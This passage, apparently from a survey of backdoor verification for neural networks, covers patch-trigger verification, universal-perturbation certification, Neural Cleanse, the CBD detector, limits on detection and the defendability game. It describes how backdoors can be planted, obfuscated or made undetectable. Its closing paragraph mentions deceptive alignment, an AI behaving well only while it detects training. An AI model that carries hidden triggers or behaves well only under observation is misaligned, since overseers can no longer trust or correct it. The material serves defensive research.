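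Often each image has some patch that works on it, and the verifier has to consider several images together to rule out a patch that works on all of them. One example is the network for (u or v) and (not u or not v), where u is the patched pixel and class 2 is the target. The patch works on the image v = 0 if u < ¾ and on the image v = 1 if u > ¼. Values between ¼ and ¾ work on both, and these are the false triggers that real-valued pixels allow. With the penalty term that removes false triggers, the conditions become u < ⅛ and u > ⅞. Each image still has patches that work, but no patch works on both, so the network has no trigger.

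### Pham and Sun's procedure

In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun combine this idea with a statistical test, to show that no patch of a given size reaches a success rate θ for a chosen target class:

1. Draw K test images at random.
2. For each position of the patch and each image, bound the scores while the patched pixels vary. Pham and Sun use DeepPoly, one of the bound-propagation methods described earlier.
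3. Discard the position if, on some image, the target's upper bound is below a rival's lower bound.
4. Otherwise, ask a solver whether any single patch can satisfy the linear conditions for all K images. If not, discard the position.
5. If no position is left, count the round as safe, since no patch of this size works on all K images.
6. Repeat with new images until the share of safe rounds settles the question.

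A trigger that works on 90% of images works on all five randomly chosen images with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If such a trigger exists, at most about 41% of rounds can be safe in the long run, so a much larger share of safe rounds is evidence that no such trigger exists.

The test stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With error rates of 1% and a tolerance of 0.01 around the 41%, 95 safe rounds in a row are enough. The procedure needed 95 rounds for target digit 0 on a network with three hidden layers of 10 ReLUs. Digit 2 took 188 rounds, which implies that about 55 were not safe.

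A single image is usually easy to attack, so K can't be too small. But a larger K raises the share of safe rounds that the test must exceed, as does a lower θ. The table gives the fewest rounds that could settle the test, and the average time per target class for two of the networks.

| K | θ | Most safe rounds if a trigger exists | Fewest rounds | 3 layers of 10 ReLUs | 5 layers of 50 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
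| 5 | 90% | 41% | 95 | 32 min | 5.7 h |
| 10 | 90% | 65% | 150 | 47 min | 8.2 h |
| 5 | 80% | 67% | 155 | 56 min | 9.2 h |
| 10 | 80% | 89% | 206 | 69 min | 10 h (time limit) |

Pham and Sun tested for 3×3 triggers in 51 MNIST networks, all trained on clean data. Forty-five were small, with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons and ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations. The other six were three larger fully connected ReLU networks and three convolutional ones.

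They first checked every network and target class against the first 100 test images, without the statistical test. In 455 of 510 cases (89%), they proved that no patch makes the network assign the target class to all of these images, excluding images that it misclassified or already assigned to that class. Running times ranged from 14 seconds to just under six hours. This guarantee is weak because a trigger that fails on one of the images could still work on all the others.

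They ran the full procedure on only six small networks. It worked best with K = 5 and θ = 90%, excluding triggers for all ten target classes on three networks and for nine on a fourth. On a tanh network with five layers of 50 neurons, it always reached the ten-hour limit.

On one of the clean networks, the procedure found patches that worked on at least 80% of images for two target classes. Nobody had planted them, so finding a trigger of only nine pixels doesn't prove that the network was attacked.

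Pham and Sun also trained 45 networks with a white square stamped on a fifth of the training images. The attack reached a success rate of 80% on 33 of these networks, and the search recovered the exact square in all 33, in 50 seconds on average. But they ran the search only on images where the square was known to work, so this was easier than scanning an unknown network.

Current verifiers could probably improve on these 2022 results, since DeepPoly doesn't split and the newer tools are well suited to queries in which only nine inputs vary. The number of positions would still be a problem for larger images. A 3×3 patch has 49,284 possible positions in a 224×224 image, and checking them at one second each would take almost 14 hours per image and target class.

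### One perturbation shared by many images

Patch-shaped regions do not help against a faint pattern that covers the whole image. But the attacker has to add the same pattern, called a universal perturbation, to every image, and a verifier can use this constraint.

The two-input network shows the difference. The inputs (0, 2) and (0, −2) both belong to class 1, with a margin of 0.5. If we add the same δ = (δ₁, δ₂) to both, with each coordinate at most 0.4 in size, the margins become

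0.5 − δ₁ − δ₂ and 0.5 − δ₁ + δ₂.

Neither input can be certified separately, because δ = (0.4, 0.4) makes the first margin negative and δ = (0.4, −0.4) makes the second negative. But the margins add up to 1 − 2δ₁, which is at least 0.2, so the same perturbation can't make both negative. Any shared perturbation therefore leaves at least one of the two inputs in class 1.

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, apply this to whole batches of images. They first bound every margin from below by a linear function of δ. A mixed-integer solver then looks for the δ that leaves the fewest images with positive bounds. It needs one binary variable per image and one for each of the image's rival classes, so 100 images in ten classes require 1,000, however large the network is. The table gives the share of images that each approach guarantees,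 averaged over three batches of 100:

| Network | ε (ℓ∞) | Separate | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, ordinary training | 8/255 | 52.33% | 63.33% |
| MNIST, four-layer convolutional, ordinary training | 6/255 | 69.00% | 78.67% |
| MNIST, four-layer convolutional, adversarial training | 32/255 | 54.33% | 67.00% |
| CIFAR-10, larger residual network, adversarial training | 1/255 | 51.00% | 54.67% |
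| CIFAR-10, larger residual network, adversarial training | 3/255 | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows the limit of the method. Sharing δ can't help once the linear bounds are too loose.

If a batch is a random sample, an accuracy guarantee for the batch also yields a lower one for new images. At 90% confidence, the guarantee drops by about 11.5 percentage points with a batch of 100 images, or 3.5 with 1,000. For one MNIST network at ε = 6/255, Zeng and colleagues guaranteed at least 84.73% accuracy on new images under any shared perturbation.

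When the method was applied to networks backdoored with a faint trigger pattern of ℓ∞ size 5/255, the guaranteed accuracy fell sharply before ε reached that size, and at a much smaller ε than for a clean network. A low guarantee doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, but the comparison with a clean network was informative. When the trigger was a visible patch of ℓ∞ size 1, clean and backdoored networks gave the same results.

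Zeng and colleagues found a partial workaround for this. They trained new networks adversarially on the suspicious data, and the attacker's target class then had a much higher certified accuracy than the other classes. But the method requires the training data and is a heuristic rather than a proof.

### Later work on shared perturbations

More recent methods tighten the bounds themselves. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) improves the relaxation for several images together instead of one at a time. In four test cases, this proved that no single perturbation worked on all the images, where refining each image's bounds separately had failed. Another tool, RABBit, added branch and bound.

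*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits on the difference between a neuron's values on two inputs. If a ReLU's weighted sum is higher by d on one input than on the other, its output is higher by between 0 and d. Knowing the sign of the difference therefore tightens the bounds, even if the neuron remains unstable on both inputs. Across 817 problems, the paper's tool, SABRE, beat methods that split on individual neurons. These problems concern how far outputs can differ between nearby inputs, so it isn't yet clear how much the idea would help with triggers.

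None of this work provides a scanner for large networks. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, still lists proofs for very large models as a research direction, along with splitting networks into blocks that can be verified separately. Wurm's Σ₂ᵖ-completeness theorem makes it unlikely that any exact scanner could be fast on every network.

### Neural Cleanse

Most detectors don't attempt a proof. Neural Cleanse, from 2019, is one of the best known. For each class, it uses gradient descent to find a pattern and a mask that together make the network assign clean images to that class. The mask determines where the pattern goes, and the search penalises large masks to favour small triggers. If one class needs a far smaller mask than the others, Neural Cleanse reports that class as the likely target.

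Like an attack on a robustness query, the search can only give an upper bound, in this case on the size of the smallest trigger. If it fails to find a trigger, one may still exist. Pham and Sun found that clean networks can have effective triggers too, so false alarms are also likely.

### A detector with a guarantee

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) describe *CBD*, which they call the first certified backdoor detector. It relies on the fact that a practical trigger has to work despite some noise. If the trigger is also faint, every image lies close to a region where the model predicts the target class, and random noise will often move the image into that region.

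CBD takes one image from each class, makes many copies of it with random Gaussian noise added, and records how often the network predicts each class. It averages these frequencies over the images and takes the largest average. For a clean network with four classes, the noisy copies mostly keep their image's class, so the largest average is about ¼. If a backdoor sends 40% of the noisy copies from the other three classes to class 4, and class 4's own copies stay there, the largest average is (3 × 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55.

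The defender decides what counts as high by training up to 100 clean networks on a small set of clean images and computing the same statistic for each. CBD raises an alarm if the suspicious network's statistic is higher than those of almost all the clean networks.

The guarantee uses the same mathematics as randomised smoothing. Let π be the lowest probability, over the chosen images, that a noisy image with the trigger gets the target class, and let s be the alarm threshold. CBD is certain to raise an alarm if the trigger's ℓ2 size is below

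σ · (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With the σ of 1.14 that Xiang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, a trigger with π = 0.95 and a threshold of s = 0.4, this is about 2.2. A white 3×3 square on a black background has size 5.2. For the guarantee to cover it, the trigger would have to survive the noise more than 99.999% of the time.

The defender doesn't know π or the trigger's size, so the formula can't certify that a network is clean. The absence of an alarm rules out only triggers that are faint enough and robust enough to satisfy the condition.

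Xiang and colleagues first tested random patterns with an ℓ2 size of at most 0.75. With the best settings, CBD detected all the backdoored networks for traffic signs and house numbers, 98% for CIFAR-10 and 72% for TinyImageNet. In the same order, the guarantee covered 98%, 84%, 98% and 40% of the backdoored networks, and CBD wrongly flagged 0%, 0%, 6% and 10% of the clean ones.

The next table gives their results for square patches, with 20 backdoored networks per dataset:

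| Dataset | Neural Cleanse: detected | Neural Cleanse: false positives | CBD: detected | CBD: guaranteed | CBD: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic signs (GTSRB) | 50% | 20% | 90% | 15% | 0% |
| house numbers (SVHN) | 80% | 40% | 95% | 65% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 20% | 75% | 25% | 25% |

CBD does better than Neural Cleanse here, but most of its detections on traffic signs and CIFAR-10 have no guarantee. It also can't detect triggers that vary subtly from image to image. Xiang and colleagues reply that noise usually disables such triggers, so a user could defend against them by adding noise to every input and taking a majority vote.

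### Detection without knowledge of the attacker

All these methods assume something about the trigger, such as its shape, its size or its resistance to noise. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that a detector needs such assumptions. In the paper's model, an attacker replaces some of the training data with samples from another distribution, and the network is then trained as usual. The detector receives the trained network and some clean samples, and has to decide whether the attack happened.

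If there are infinitely many possible data points, every detector has some attacker against which it does no better than a coin toss. This remains true even if the detector sees the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly. With a finite number |X| of possible data points, an error rate of α requires at least about

√(β · |X| · ln(1/2α))

training samples, where a smaller β means that clean and backdoored data must differ more. With β = 0.5 and α = 0.01, 1,000 possible data points require about 43 samples. MNIST has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, which would require about 10⁹⁴⁴.

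A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean data are drawn uniformly from all |X| possible values, and the attacker's data are drawn uniformly from a random half of them. The two kinds of training set cannot be told apart until some value appears twice. Repeats become likely only once the number of samples approaches the square root of |X|.

The definition is so broad that data from half of the possible values count as a backdoor even if the trained network behaves perfectly well. The theorem is therefore good evidence against universal detectors, but it doesn't conflict with Pham and Sun's results. They ask whether a 3×3 trigger exists, which depends only on the finished network and the images, while Pichler and colleagues ask how the network was produced.

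Pichler and colleagues also object that results for almost all published defences are reported only on backdoored networks. Such results give no false positive rate, so a detector that always raises an alarm would look perfect.

### Defendability

Detection becomes possible in theory if the defender only has to judge one input at a time. In 2025, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, defined this task as a game:

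1. The attacker chooses a function f from a known class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class, which differs from f at x* but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which.

The two theories make quite different assumptions:

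| | Pichler and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did someone tamper with the training data? | Does this input activate a backdoor? |
| Trigger | any change that makes the data different enough | a random input that the attacker doesn't choose |
| Attacker's power | replaces part of the training data | replaces the function, but can change few outputs |
| Defender's data | clean samples | samples labelled by the suspicious function |
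| Defender's access | the trained weights | a full description of the function, and the input in question |

With unlimited computation, the defender's chance of losing is proportional to ε times the class's VC dimension, up to a maximum of ½. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the class is. The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

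The defender's winning strategy is to predict the label of the given input from a few other inputs, and to reject the input if the function returns a different label. The defender uses so few samples that f and f* probably agree on all of them, so the prediction is a guess at what the original function would have returned. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the prediction reliable.

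The strategy takes exponential time in general, but it is fast if a fast algorithm can learn functions in the class from examples. Christiano and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing on Boolean circuits of polynomial size. The attacker can obfuscate the circuit to hide the special case for x*, even from someone who can read every gate. ReLU networks can simulate such circuits gate by gate, so the result should apply to them too.

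Detecting a backdoor is harder when the defender has no specific input to judge. Christiano and colleagues chose to study single inputs because of the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that let a malicious trainer produce adversarial examples at will. Each backdoor depends on a secret vector, and anyone who has the vector can confirm the backdoor by running the network twice.

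For some simple classes, a defender can do better by examining how the function reaches its answer. In a decision tree of polynomial size, a random input rarely reaches a very deep leaf, but a backdoor that affects few inputs has to involve one. If inputs are uniformly distributed, the defender therefore only needs to check the depth of the leaf that the given input reaches, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

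Christiano and colleagues are interested in such defences because they see backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well only while it detects signs of training. They note that the analogy is imperfect because the trigger in the game is random, whereas a deceptive system's trigger would come from its training, perhaps through the same learning process that the general strategy relies on.
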